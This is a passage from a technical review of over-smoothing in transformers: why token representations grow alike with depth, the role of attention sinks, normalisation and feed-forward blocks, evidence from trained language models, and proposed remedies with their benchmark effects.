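A real matrix H has many eigenvalues, and the largest factor |1 + vλ| eventually dominates. Dovonon and colleagues prove that the uniform pattern dominates if all eigenvalues of H are positive, but not if they all lie between −1 and 0. In the second case, a single dominant factor still makes every token a multiple of one vector, though the tokens can differ in length and sign. The rank then collapses to one without the tokens becoming identical, as in the example with two opposite clusters.

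Their proof assumes positive attention weights, which excludes causal masks. It also leaves out normalisation and feed-forward blocks, because the eigenvalues of the combined layer no longer follow from those of its parts. To test the criterion in complete networks, they trained models whose H had eigenvalues only between −1 and 0, or only between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-100, the models with negative eigenvalues smoothed less and those with positive eigenvalues smoothed more, as predicted. On ImageNet, the constraint hardly affected the mean cosine or the high/low ratio. They suspect normalisation is the reason, since negative rescaling weights in a Pre-LN layer reverse the effect of H.

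### Averaging in trained attention heads

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) analyses one attention update at a time, so it does not need to assume identical layers. It includes the causal mask and normalisation, and compares attention that mixes no tokens with attention that averages all earlier tokens equally. Suppose the value–output matrix is w times the identity and each token is s times as long as its normalised version. The paper proves that denser attention then makes tokens more alike if w is positive and less alike if w lies between −s and 0. For s = 1, the second range matches the one in which Dovonon and colleagues show that the uniform pattern cannot dominate.

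In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral 7B, the value–output matrices lowered the mean cosine similarity between tokens, and the attention weights raised it by slightly more on average. Replacing the attention matrix with a uniform one raised similarity much more. About half the heads met the condition under which denser attention must increase similarity, and few met the opposite condition.

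This is good evidence that averaging pushes tokens together in real language models, as the simplified equations assume. Súkeník and colleagues studied one head at a time and scaled up its output to the size of the token vectors, so their measurements show the direction of each effect, but not how large it is in a working layer or how much the whole layer smooths.

### Why the whole network may not collapse

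Dovonon and colleagues measured how much each component changed the mean cosine similarity between tokens in seven models with ordinary weights. Attention raised it in all seven, by between 0.04 and 0.26. Feed-forward blocks lowered it in three and raised it in four, so they do not reliably counteract attention. Normalisation lowered it in five, which is possible because learned rescaling of the axes changes the angles between token vectors.

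Liu and colleagues found a clearer role for feed-forward blocks when they trained four GPT-2-style models that differed only in the width of these blocks. The tokens aligned less as the blocks got wider. But wider blocks also add parameters, so the tokens could be more diverse because the blocks separate them directly, or because a model with more capacity learns better weights throughout.

Training may counteract smoothing. Liu and colleagues found that token similarity in Olmo 3 7B rose most consistently with depth at initialisation. The correlation between similarity and depth weakened during training and eventually became negative. Hoang and colleagues compared trained transformers with copies whose attention and feed-forward weights they replaced with random numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effective rank at the output was 53% of its maximum with the trained weights and about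 1% with random ones. The average over six transformers was 42% with trained weights and between 7% and 23% with random ones, depending on which of three methods they used to draw the numbers. Qwen2.5-32B was an exception, because one of the three methods gave it a higher rank than training did.

These results suggest that clustering theory describes untrained networks better than it describes trained language models. Training on next-word prediction favours keeping tokens apart, but other objectives may not. *ShiftRAG* finds stronger alignment in models trained both to generate text and to encode it for retrieval.

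Many heads also avoid averaging by attending almost entirely to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this token has an unusually small value vector, even though its hidden-state vector is long. A head that attends to it therefore adds almost nothing to the other tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks help deep models avoid excessive mixing, and predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts.

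Other heads also prevent mixing by attending mainly to the current token. Súkeník and colleagues found that 6% of heads in GPT-2 Medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention on the current token. They argue that sinks are more common because they often require smaller weights.

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, instead count sinks as a form of collapse, because an attention matrix in which every row selects the first token has rank one. But if that token's value vector is zero, the update is also zero, and the residual connection leaves every token unchanged. A low-rank attention matrix is therefore not evidence that the tokens are alike. The ranks measured in VGGT are also those of attention matrices, so they are not evidence of this either.

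Sinks could cause some of the measured similarity. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, Súkeník and colleagues found no token with a positive cosine to the first one. This lets any head use the first token as a sink, but it also gives the other tokens a shared component. If each had a cosine of −0.5 with the first token, that component alone would add 0.25 to the cosine between any two of them. Tokens could therefore look alike even if attention had not averaged away their differences.

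Similarity between tokens may also be useful. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats it as a problem only when tokens lose the information that distinguishes them. A few directions can hold a lot of information. For example, a linear classifier that identifies which of 11 positions contains an answer needs at most ten. Hoang and colleagues tested this task on a Mamba2 model and on a version with some attention layers. Both models kept only 10% to 12% of their highest effective rank, but the classifier's accuracy at the output was 55% for the Mamba2 model and 91% for the version with attention.

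### Remedies and their effect on performance

If over-smoothing limits performance, reducing it should help. Masumura and Taki changed attention so that each layer combines its scores with a running average of the scores from earlier layers. The peak at a cosine of 1 disappeared in both GPT-2 and an image transformer. The change adds no parameters, and the table shows its effect on performance.

| Model and task | Ordinary attention | With running average |
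|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, WikiText-103 perplexity | 20.85 | 19.61 |
| LLaMA-style model, WikiText-103 perplexity | 14.49 | 14.29 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet accuracy | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 accuracy | 73.1% | 72.6% |
| ViT-Large, CIFAR-100 accuracy | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The last three rows give the better of two settings. The gains suggest that the remedy works, but the explanation for it may still be wrong, because the running average also gives later layers direct access to earlier attention patterns. In networks without residual connections, where collapse is most severe, the change raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 57% to 86% with four layers. With 12 layers, both versions performed at chance.

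Liu and colleagues target similarity more directly with a dispersion loss, which penalises small angles between the tokens of a sequence during training. The loss made tokens less aligned in small models and, when used throughout pretraining, raised the average benchmark score by 1.17 points, or 3.3%. By contrast, training Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 left their tokens about as aligned as those in the ordinary versions.

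Tao and colleagues add a second path to each layer, which averages nearby tokens in early layers and increasingly distant ones later. At eight times the training length, their model scored 83% on NoLiMa, a test of finding information in long texts, about 30 and 50 percentage points above two other modified forms of attention. They present the path as a remedy for collapse, but it adds more averaging. Part of the benefit may come from the new route between distant tokens. In VGGT, stronger token merging reduced errors in estimated camera positions and made the network up to eight times faster, but it also changed how many tokens the model processed.

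Lower similarity between tokens is not always better, as Zhang and Papyan showed with Laplacian heads. Of these remedies, the dispersion loss most directly tests whether lower similarity improves a model, because it leaves the architecture unchanged. But an extra penalty can also improve a model by discouraging overfitting. A control with an equally strong penalty that leaves the angles between tokens unchanged would show whether the lower similarity causes the gain.
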